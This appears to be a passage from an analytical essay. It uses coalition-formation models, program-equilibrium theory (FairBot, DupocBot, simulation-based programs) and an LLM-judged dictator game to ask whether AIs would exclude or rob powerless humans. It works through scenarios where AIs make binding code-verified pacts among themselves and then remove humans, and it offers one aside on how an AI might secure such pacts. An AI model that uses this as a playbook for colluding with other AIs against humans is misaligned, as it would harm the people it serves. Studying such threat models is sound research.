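Excluding one group can alarm the remaining AIs for two reasons. It gives them evidence about what the excluders are willing to do, and it changes which groups are strong enough to exclude others.

Assadi's essay alludes to Martin Niemöller's lines about those who did not speak out when the Nazis came for others. Niemöller was a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He counted these people as Christians, and the regime's treatment of them showed him that he had been wrong about whom it would target.

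How much a witness learns from a robbery depends on what it already believed. Suppose AI B robs a human, and AI A wants to know whether B is dangerous to it. A believes that 20 percent of AIs would rob anyone weaker than themselves, 10 percent would rob only humans, and the rest would rob nobody. The robbery raises A's estimate that B would rob anyone weaker from 20 percent to 67 percent. If A instead believes that 60 percent of AIs would rob only humans, and still 20 percent would rob anyone weaker, the same robbery raises its estimate only to 25 percent, because A thinks most AIs that rob humans are no danger to other AIs. Similarly, people don't fear a man who takes eggs from his hens, because they don't expect him to treat people the same way. If A can read B's code well enough to know what B would do, A may learn nothing new from the robbery.

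Economists have studied a similar question about governments that default on their debts. Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, distinguish two kinds of reputation. With a partial reputation, a government's conduct in a relationship affects trust only in that relationship. With a general reputation, a government that seems untrustworthy in one relationship seems untrustworthy in others too. In their model, a general reputation can support large debts, because a government that defaults also damages its other relationships. Assadi's argument works only if AIs have general reputations, so that an AI that robs humans loses the trust of other AIs.

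Foreign investors seem to judge governments in a way that lies between the two. Wellhausen's *The Shield of Nationality* uses statistics and case studies to examine what happens when governments break contracts with foreign firms. Firms of the victim's nationality tend to take the breach as a warning and either fight it or leave, while firms of other nationalities mostly appear indifferent. A government with investors from many countries can therefore mistreat one group without frightening all of them. If AIs reacted as these firms do, robbing humans would mainly alarm those most like humans, such as uploads or AIs close to obsolescence.

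But it isn't always clear whom a government has singled out. In May 2009, nine people died in a fire at a Russian-owned slot machine hall in Ukraine, and the government ordered all of the country's 100,000 gambling establishments to close. An Estonian company with 24 casinos in Ukraine sent its 655 employees home without pay. Wellhausen recounts that almost half of the casinos seemed to be open again a day after the official shutdown, including other branches of the Russian firm whose hall had burned. Owners who relied on the wording of the order would have misjudged whom it would affect.

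### When removing the weak upsets the balance

An AI might know exactly what its peers are like and still fear an exclusion, because removing one party can leave another exposed. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2007), in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, model this for societies whose institutions cannot make political promises binding. A simple version has these rules:

- Each party has a fixed amount of power.
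- Any group with more than half of the remaining power can remove everyone else.
- Those who are removed get nothing, and their power no longer counts.
- The survivors share all the resources in proportion to their power. Each party wants above all to survive, and then wants the survivors' total power to be as small as possible, since that makes its own share larger.
- No promise binds, so a group that has just removed someone can turn on its own members.

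A group lasts if it is a self-enforcing coalition, one with no subgroup able and willing to exclude more members. In the model, exclusion can stop before only one member is left, because parties look ahead and refuse to join a group that would later exclude them. The economist Gordon Tullock had expected juntas to shrink to one man, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe in a paper on juntas.

Suppose AI A has a power of 4, AI B has 3 and humans have 2. A alone cannot remove the other two, because their combined power is 5. Any pair could remove the third party, but the stronger member of the pair would then have more than half of the remaining power.

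| Pair | Power of the pair, out of 9 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | A has 4 of the 7 and removes B |
| A and humans | 6 | A has 4 of the 6 and removes the humans |
| B and humans | 5 | B has 3 of the 5 and removes the humans |

The weaker member of each pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three parties survive. B protects the humans purely out of self-interest, because without them it would be at A's mercy. Assadi's fear of being next is justified here, even if B knows everything about A's character.

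Now suppose three AIs have powers of 5, 4 and 3, and humans have 0.1. No AI has more than half of the total. If two AIs removed the third, they would face the same problem as before, because the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, even if the humans were still there to help. But the three AIs together can safely remove the humans. Afterwards, no AI has more than half of the remaining 12 units of power and no pair is stable, so the three AIs are a self-enforcing coalition and the exclusion stops with the humans.

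How evenly the AIs are matched matters more than the humans' absolute strength. Suppose two AIs have powers of 5 and 4.95, and humans again have 0.1. If the AIs removed the humans, the stronger AI would have just over half of the remaining power and could remove the other. While the humans remain, it has just under half, so it can't. The weaker AI therefore has to keep the humans, although they hold only about 1 percent of the total power.

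Humans could also survive as useful allies. Suppose they have 1.5 units of power in the case with three AIs. The two weaker AIs and the humans then have 8.5 of the 13.5 units, enough to remove the strongest AI. This coalition is self-enforcing because no member has more than half of its power and any pair of members would be unstable. The two weaker AIs prefer it to a coalition of all three AIs because it raises their shares from 33 to 47 percent and from 25 to 35 percent. If the humans had only 0.5 units, the AI with 4 would have more than half of the group's 7.5 and could remove both partners, so the AI with 3 would not join.

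In this model, fear protects a weak party only if removing that party would upset the balance among the others. Fully powerless humans never tip that balance, so they have no protection. Whichever AIs would end up in control if the humans did not exist can also remove the humans, and doing so makes none of those AIs more vulnerable.

The model also helps explain why Alaska is different. If all parties have nearly equal power, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on members are self-enforcing. Four parties are unstable because three of them can remove the fourth and form a stable group. Seven are stable because any majority that removed the rest would have four, five or six members, and groups of those sizes break up again. Fifty equally powerful states with no binding constitution would therefore end with 31 robbing the other 19. A state that could not tell which side it would be on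 would have a 38 percent chance of losing everything and would gain nothing on average, since the winners only divide what the losers lose. All fifty therefore have a reason to keep a rule that protects each of them. Powerless humans, however, would be among the losers every time, and the AIs would know this in advance.

The model may understate how safe humans are because it treats power as fixed, while property can make its new owner stronger. Suppose the AIs again have 5, 4 and 3 units of power, and the humans' land and factories would give 3 more to whoever took them. If the strongest AI took everything, it would have 8 of 15 units and could remove the other two, so those two have a reason to defend the humans against it. But if each AI took a third, they would have 6, 5 and 4, and would still hold one another in check. Humans gain some protection if the AIs cannot agree on a safe division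 or cannot check that everyone keeps to it.

The rule that promises are not binding matters even more. In the example with powers of 4, 3 and 2, the two AIs spare the humans only because A cannot commit to sparing B afterwards.

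## How agents that read each other's code can bind themselves

In the example with powers of 4, 3 and 2, AI A would promise to spare AI B if B helped it remove the humans, since this would raise A's share of the resources from 44 to 57 percent. But once the humans were gone, A would do better by breaking its promise, and B knows this. B could rely on the promise only if B could read it in A's code and knew that A would have to run that code.

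Theorists have analyzed such promises mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player also wants to be able to bind itself.

### Program equilibrium

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The program receives the other player's program as input and then cooperates or defects on its player's behalf. This is possible because a program is both a list of instructions to run and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different program.

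The simplest program that sustains cooperation cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and trace the idea to papers from the 1980s. The table uses the same payoffs as before and shows what two players receive if each submits CliqueBot, a program that always defects (DefectBot) or one that always cooperates (CooperateBot).

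| | B submits CliqueBot | B submits DefectBot | B submits CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A submits CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A submits DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A submits CooperateBot** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both submit CliqueBot, both cooperate and get 2. If A submits any other program, B's CliqueBot will detect the difference and defect, so A will get 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch. Defection was dominant in the ordinary game because A could change its own move without changing B's. Here, changing A's program also changes what B's program does.

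Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets at most 1. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The argument also assumes that each player runs the program it showed the other.

CliqueBot is too strict to be very useful. If one of two CliqueBots has an extra blank line in its code, they defect against each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls such tests for equality fragile. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Adding a list of other acceptable programs helps a little, but someone has to write the list beforehand and check that every program on it would cooperate in return. AIs from different developers would need to test what a program does rather than how it is written.

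### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of whole numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about programs because any program can be represented as a number.

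As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when the other program will cooperate too. A player facing FairBot can therefore get at most 2, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

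Löb's theorem states that if axioms of this kind can prove the conditional "if X has a proof, then X is true" for some statement X, they can also prove X itself. If they could prove the conditional for every X, they could therefore prove everything, including that 0 equals 1. Consistent axioms of this kind therefore cannot prove the conditional for every X, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths.

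In the case of two FairBots, X is the statement that both cooperate. The axioms can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" because a proof of X would make the FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues' argument works even if different people wrote the two programs:

1. By its code, the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second cooperates. The second FairBot's code contains the same rule about the first.
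2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. It can easily be turned into a proof that the first cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. By step 1, each FairBot then cooperates.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs and simple logic, so the axioms can prove their conclusion: if "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove that both cooperate.
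6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

The FairBots can be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common to support these steps. So two AIs don't need to be copies of each other, or come from the same developer, to cooperate this way.

### Limiting the search

FairBot as described may have to search infinitely many possible proofs, which no real machine could do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses this theorem to analyse a program that searches only for proofs of at most k characters. The paper calls the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. If k is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate.

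Most experts find this surprising. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. About 95 percent guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect. They usually reasoned that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end, which no proof of limited length could contain.

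The actual proof avoids this regress with a sentence that refers to itself. Call it S, and let it mean "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument then goes as follows, leaving aside the lengths of the proofs:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Anyone with this proof can establish S, and can also establish that S has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs cooperate.
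2. The programs find that proof, so they do cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S means, so the argument so far is a proof of S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The bounded version of the theorem ensures that the necessary proofs are short enough for the programs to find when k is large.

The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror image of DupocBot, now called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. It therefore never defects against a program that cooperates. But two CupodBots with long enough searches defect against each other, by the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. A CupodBot defects when it finds a proof, so the self-fulfilling prediction is that both will defect, whereas for two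 DupocBots it is that both will cooperate.

A CupodBot also does badly against a DupocBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the DupocBot would defect while the CupodBot cooperated, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for every search length in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. With the payoffs used here, the CupodBot, which is the more trusting program, gets 0 and the DupocBot gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results by computer in the proof language Lean, including the one about two DupocBots. They also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead to the other's defection. Critch and colleagues had expected this program to cooperate with CooperateBot, but with a long enough search it defects against everyone. Since specialists can misjudge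 a program of a few lines, an AI that writes a commitment to protect its allies would be wise to prove what the commitment will do.

Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two DupocBots to cooperate. The theorem shows only that some k is large enough, and Levine lists the required size as an open problem. Trying every possible string would take far too long, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues point out that a more efficient search can avoid this. If the first string that each program tries is the proof that they cooperate, both finish in a fraction of a second. AIs could send each other this proof along with their code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

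### Running the other program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that AIs built from large neural networks may be too hard to reason about. Proving what such a program will do may be difficult or impossible, but another program can still run it to see what it does.

If two programs each run the other before deciding, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the other. Otherwise it runs the other program to see how that program would treat it, and does the same.

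Suppose ε is 10 percent and both players submit this program. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 10 percent chance of cooperating without running the other, so the chain contains ten programs on average, counting the first. The last one cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran, so both players always cooperate. The chain resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between players who use tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

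A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 3 in the 10 percent of cases where the other program cooperates without checking its opponent, and 1 in the rest. The average is 1.2, well below the 2 the player would get by cooperating. At an ε of 50 percent, DefectBot would average exactly 2, so with these payoffs ε must be no higher than that. The random step also slightly lowers the program's own payoff against DefectBot, to an average of 0.9, whereas FairBot would get 1.

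Programs that simulate and programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, pairs the simulating program with DupocBot. The simulating program either copies DupocBot or cooperates outright, so it is easy to prove that it cooperates if DupocBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate too, so Löb's theorem applies again. Oesterheld finds that four such programs all cooperate with each other when their settings are suitable, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. AIs could thus bind themselves to one another without agreeing on a method.

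### Three or more players

The proof method extends easily to larger groups. Suppose three programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other two will. A proof that all three cooperate would make them all do so, and Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists. But if one of the three is a DefectBot, the other two cannot find the proofs they need, so they also defect against each other. Punishing only the defector requires more elaborate programs.

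Simulation runs into problems sooner. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, which each simulate two more. If ε, the chance that a program skips simulation, is 10 percent, each program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so their number tends to grow exponentially. The process has only an 11 percent chance of ever ending.

A program could instead pick one of the other players at random and simulate only that one. Cooper and colleagues use a small game to show how this can fail. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other, or do nothing. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. Defecting becomes unprofitable only if player 1 takes 3 from it and player 3 also stops cooperating, which takes away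 another 3 and leaves player 2 with 5.

Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may be cheating, or it may be punishing player 3 for cheating. If player 1 fines the wrong player, the cheat receives the fine.

Cooper and colleagues' solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. If there have been none, each program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates each earlier round by running every program, including itself, on a shortened version of the list. The simulations then end together, and each program can see who defected first. If programs also store the results they have already computed, the amount of computation stays manageable.

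Without a shared list, this method still works in the game just described but fails in some others. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with extra gold gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. To stop him, the other two must both hire a lawyer, who enforces an equal split that leaves everyone with 9. A pirate could submit a program that uses private random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time. The others' simulations use different random numbers, so they may show the program cooperating when it actually defects, and one of the two may see a defection that the other misses. The defecting pirate can then average more than 10.6, however the others respond to what they see.

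The pirates, like the governments deciding on sanctions, need to punish together, and a shared list of random numbers lets them do so. Every program's simulations then show the same behaviour, and each program can also treat the use of private random numbers as a breach. AIs could probably set up a shared source of random numbers without much difficulty, but all the members would need to use it.

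A program equilibrium also protects players only against others who deviate alone. Two players might both gain by changing their programs together at a third player's expense. Barasz and colleagues list a related case as an open problem, in which three agents that can read each other's code must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. The coalitions of AIs and humans face much the same problem.

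### The coalition examples with binding promises

The examples below keep the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues' coalition model, including shares in proportion to power, except that promises can now bind.

Suppose first that only the AIs can make binding promises to one another. Humans have no code to show, and they cannot read the AIs' code well enough to rely on a promise in it. Two AIs, A and B, have 4 and 3 units of power, and humans have 2. A submits a program that will help remove the humans and never move against B, provided B's program makes the same commitment towards A. B submits a matching program. Neither takes a risk, because each program acts only if the other contains the promise. The two AIs remove the humans and then stop. A's share of the total power rises from 44 to 57 percent, and B's from 33 to 43 percent.

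Now suppose humans can make and check binding promises too. B gets 43 percent if it joins A, but 60 percent if it joins the humans, because they have less power than A and take a smaller share. The humans get 33 percent with A and 40 percent with B. B and the humans therefore prefer each other. Together they have 5 of the 9 units of power, enough to remove A, the strongest party.

The humans are left out of the first version because they cannot take part in binding promises. Their weakness can't be the reason, since they are the weakest party in both versions. In the second version, they can take part, and being weaker than A makes them the better partner.

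The humans mainly need B to promise not to remove them, since B would have 3 of the pair's 5 units and could otherwise do so afterwards. They could not remove B, so B has little need for a promise from them. Humans who could reliably check an AI's code but could not bind themselves might therefore do just as well in this example. They would help B because it was in their interest.

These results depend on the rule that power fixes each party's share. If commitments could also set the shares, A could offer the humans half, more than the 40 percent they get from B. B could then offer A 55 percent and keep 45 for itself, and the humans could respond with a new offer. Any two of the three form a majority, so for every division there is another that two of them prefer. The bidding could go on until two parties had irrevocably bound themselves, and any of the three could be left out.

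The table applies the original rule on shares to all the earlier examples.

| Powers | No promise binds | Only the AIs can bind themselves | Humans can too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs 4 and 3, humans 2 | Everyone survives | The AIs remove the humans | AI 3 and the humans remove AI 4 |
| AIs 5 and 4.95, humans 0.1 | Everyone survives | The AIs remove the humans | AI 4.95 and the humans remove AI 5 |
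| AIs 5, 4 and 3, humans 0.1 | The AIs remove the humans | AIs 4 and 3 remove AI 5 and the humans | AIs 4 and 3 remove AI 5 and the humans |
| AIs 5, 4 and 3, humans 1.5 | AIs 4 and 3 and the humans remove AI 5 | AIs 4 and 3 remove AI 5 and the humans | AIs 4 and 3 remove AI 5 and the humans |

In three of the four examples, humans survive when the AIs can't make binding promises and lose everything when they can. The AIs had spared the humans only because they couldn't trust each other. When the AIs have powers of 5 and 4.95, a binding promise from the stronger AI protects the weaker one, which no longer needs the humans for protection. In the last example, the AIs with powers of 4 and 3 no longer need a third member, and including the humans would only reduce the AIs' shares.

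Being able to make and check binding promises saves humans in the first two examples but not in the others. It helps them only if their power can turn some group into a majority. When the two AIs are almost equally strong, even 0.1 units can be enough, and both AIs would want the humans as a partner. When the AIs have powers of 5, 4 and 3, humans would need more than 2 units, so that they and the strongest AI could outweigh the other two. With less than that, their promises would be of no use to any coalition.

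The AI with a power of 5 can read code and bind itself just as the other two can, but it loses everything along with the humans. When promises weren't binding and the humans had 0.1 units, this AI was safe because the AIs with 4 and 3 couldn't trust each other. With binding promises, those two can safely remove it, which raises their shares from 33 and 25 percent in a coalition of all three AIs to 57 and 43 percent. The AI with 5 can't win either of them over, because under the rule on shares each would get less with it than with the other.

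This weakens the fifth premise of the argument, that excluding humans gives no AI reason to think it is next. The premise holds for AIs that are already in a binding coalition, since each can read the others' promises to protect it. Before the coalition forms, no AI can be sure of a place in it, and the strongest has most to fear because it would take the largest share. It might oppose all binding commitments, or try to get every AI to join a single commitment before the others could form a smaller group. Neither would help the humans, who have 0.1 units of power. If the strongest AI blocked all commitments, the three AIs would still remove the humans, and if every AI joined a single commitment, they would have no reason to include the humans in it.

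## Whom a conditional commitment protects

The rule "cooperate only with those who reciprocate" could mean two things. It could commit an AI to not stealing from anyone who doesn't steal from it. This would protect powerless humans, because they have no means of stealing from the AI. Or it could protect only those who would stop cooperating if the AI stole from them. This would exclude powerless humans, and might also exclude an AI that never steals from anyone, even those who steal from it.

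### Five protection clauses

The table applies five possible clauses to four parties, based on what each party actually does. The twin has the same code and resources as A. The other reciprocator comes from a different developer and spares whoever spares it. The unconditional cooperator is an AI that never steals, whatever others do. The human is powerless and never gets to act.

| A protects a party that... | Twin | Differently built reciprocator | Unconditional cooperator | Powerless human |
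|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the same code as A | Yes | No | No | No |
| cooperates with A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if not stealing is enough |
| cooperates with A but not with defectors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| belongs to a named class, here AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| can harm A | Yes | If strong enough | If strong enough | No |

CliqueBot uses the same-code clause, while FairBot protects any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. To apply FairBot's clause to the human, A has to decide what counts as cooperation. The human qualifies if cooperation means only not taking, as it may in a dispute over property, but not if it means providing something, such as labour.

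The AI that wants only paperclips follows a stricter clause than FairBot's, because it also requires the other party's cooperation to depend on the AI's. FairBot would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, like the rock with "cooperate" written on it, because that behavior is easy to prove.

A could instead ask what the human would do with A's power. Humans who would have spared A would then qualify, even under a clause that also requires them to act against defectors. But A gains nothing from a favour the human will never be able to do, so it has a selfish reason to ask this question only if other AIs insist on it.

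Under a clause based only on class or power, the protected party can defect without losing protection. If A protects every AI, whatever that AI does, B can submit DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2. The same happens if A protects everyone who can harm it. Neither clause gives a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma unless A also requires the protected party to cooperate. With that requirement, "AIs only" can limit which cooperators A protects.

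Power matters more directly in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so each does better to give way to someone who won't. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, observes that players do well in Chicken by yielding to tough opponents and standing firm against soft ones. AIs whose wars would ruin both sides might give way to each other for this reason. They would have no such reason to give way to humans, who could not do them serious damage in a conflict, or to a strong AI that was known never to fight back.

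### Exploiting the unconditional cooperator

Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a serious flaw, because FairBot could defect at no risk. They propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

1. The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
2. The other program will defect against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but the axioms of Peano arithmetic aren't enough to prove this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms are consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption when it searches for the second proof.

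With the payoffs used so far, the two programs earn the following.

| | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot earns** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot earns** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot scores at least as well as FairBot against all four programs, and it scores higher against CooperateBot, which gets 0 when it plays PrudentBot. An AI that expected to meet only these programs would have no selfish reason to prefer FairBot.

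Even programs that check how their own action relates to the other program's will cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, such as CooperateBot, unless they are designed to exclude it. Oesterheld describes one program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. CooperateBot passes this test because it always cooperates. To exclude it, a program must also check whether its own defection would make the other program stop cooperating.

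Philosophers argued about this choice well before PrudentBot. David Gauthier defended the conditional cooperator, who cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), tested such principles with computer players that could read each other's strategies. He asked why a rational player should not exploit those who cooperate unconditionally, and introduced the reciprocal cooperator, who exploits them. Philipps compares the two to merchants: the conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

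Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". According to Philipps, Danielson answered that a society that supports unconditional cooperators indirectly supports the defectors who prey on them, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both. Philipps compares this to Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps then restates the policy as getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have no one to attack, and concludes that this attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

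That objection would not stop an AI without moral concerns. But the farmer could also protect the rabbits by acting against the foxes. AIs worried that a rival would gain power by taking human property would have the same two options. They could take the property themselves or punish anyone who took it.

### People with nothing to contribute

Even Gauthier's more generous clause may not cover the humans of 2100. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to derive morality from self-interest. He argues that a rational person will become a "constrained maximizer", who keeps fair agreements with others disposed to do the same, because people who can recognise a cheat will refuse to deal with one. This gives a person a reason to treat others fairly only when there is something to gain from cooperating with them. An unconditional cooperator with goods to trade offers such a gain, but a human whose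 labour nobody needs may not.

Suppose an AI gains 3 a year by trading with a human but would gain 5 a year by taking all the human's property. The human can contribute something, but the AI still does better by taking the property unless others punish it. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people too severely disabled to contribute. He also said people must not gain an advantage before bargaining by making others worse off, but this applies only among those who expect to cooperate.

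These people's inability to sign a contract is not what excludes them. Eggers, in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*, points out that the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is hypothetical, so a theory need not leave out small children or comatose patients just because they can't consent. In the earlier coalition examples, by contrast, humans sometimes lost everything because they could not make or check binding promises.

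Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that theories of this kind can include more than Gauthier suggested, and that they can justify equal moral standing for human persons in some respects and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. A powerless party can gain protection through someone who has bargaining power and cares about that party. If a few AIs cared about humans and refused to trade with any AI that robbed humans, even a selfish AI might have to spare humans to keep those trading partners.

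### Why discrimination can be stable

AIs might also acquire their protection clauses through selection, if developers or the AIs themselves copied whichever policies did best. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) examines which types of player survive selection when players can nearly always recognise each other's type. In the paper, a type discriminates if it treats some types differently from others. A type is strongly stable if, whenever a small number of other types enter the population, it earns strictly more than each of them.

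No type that treats all others alike can be strongly stable. A newcomer could copy its behaviour towards everyone in the population and differ only in how it would treat a type not yet present. The newcomer would earn exactly as much, so selection would not remove it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and many other games, such newcomers can gradually replace the original population by chance. If they are generous to the absent type, that type can then arrive and exploit them.

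A discriminating type can do better by treating its own kind well and punishing everyone else, but members of a stable population don't have to treat each other very well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. If two players each cooperate independently with a probability of 10 percent, each expects a payoff of 1.1. A type that behaves this way towards its own kind and defects against all others is strongly stable, because a rare newcomer meets it almost every time and gets at most 1 from each such meeting. Herold and Kuzmics prove that the same holds for any outcome that treats both players the same and gives them more than they could guarantee themselves alone.

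This supports the claim that successful AIs would have conditional commitments, but not that they would exclude humans. An AI that protects humans and punishes AIs that rob them also discriminates, since it treats other AIs differently according to their policies. The type in the proof punishes every stranger, including one that would have cooperated, so it isn't a model of reciprocity either.

A named class can matter because of how people treat those who associate with its members. In the model of *Spontaneous Discrimination*, each person has a physical colour and a "social colour" that others can see. After a partnership, a person's social colour may change to their partner's physical or social colour. In some equilibria both groups discriminate, and in others one group discriminates strongly while the other is colour-blind or nearly so. AIs could make the class "human" matter in this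 way by shunning any AI that dealt with humans. Even an AI with no dislike of humans would then avoid them to protect its standing with other AIs.

### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests protection clauses written in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either split them equally with a recipient or keep everything. The recipient has no say, but the dictator can read the recipient's strategy before deciding. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

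Each additional unit in a round is worth less than the one before. The value of receiving v units is the natural logarithm of 1 + v, so 60 units are worth 4.11 and 30 are worth 3.43. A dictator therefore gives up only 0.68 by sharing half, while the recipient gains 3.43.

Glass used nine strategies totaling about 500 words. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts in each of the 81 pairings and decided what the dictator's strategy required. For each strategy, the table shows how many of the nine it shared with, how many shared with it, and its total score.

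| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except those too generous to the selfish | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Anyone with a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
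| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose choice depends on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

A strategy that neither gave nor received a share would score 37.0. Each share a strategy gives lowers its score by 0.68, and each share it receives raises it by 3.43. Selfish comes last because only Generous shares with it. Generous loses far more from the four strategies that take from it than it would save by taking.

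Two other models judged the same pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions (97.5 percent), and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78 (96.3 percent). The five decisions on which at least one of them disagreed were borderline, such as whether Anti-exploiter was too generous to selfish strategies to deserve a share from Cooperation coalition. The judges easily recognised plain selfishness or generosity, but clauses about how a party treats others were harder to apply, and a clause that protects powerless humans would have to be of this kind.

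### Cooperation coalition against Chivalry

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both punish selfish strategies, but they treat the unconditional cooperator in opposite ways.

Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish strategies. It is written to share only when sharing is both necessary and sufficient to get a share in return. Generous shares anyway, so sharing with it is sufficient but not necessary. Cooperation coalition is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator with an explicit ban on helping those who share with defectors.

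Chivalry treats a recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from any recipient who would take from such a person. It acts against the foxes, whereas Cooperation coalition removes the rabbits.

The two strategies also take from each other, because each counts the other as breaking its rule about Generous. Without that disagreement, both would share. Over the two rounds they play, their combined utility is 5.5 lower than if they had shared both times. Glass suggests that a first meeting between civilizations could fail this way, with each side punishing the other for how it treats a third party.

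Glass then models what happens when authors adopt more successful strategies. How common a strategy becomes depends on its average payoff, and a parameter determines how strongly. Under the strongest selection that Glass tried on this pool, a strategy whose average payoff is 0.15 higher than another's becomes about twenty times as common in a single step. The process then leads to one of two stable outcomes:

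- **Unconditional cooperators disappear.** Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the population. Of 2,000 random starting populations, 79.6 percent ended here.
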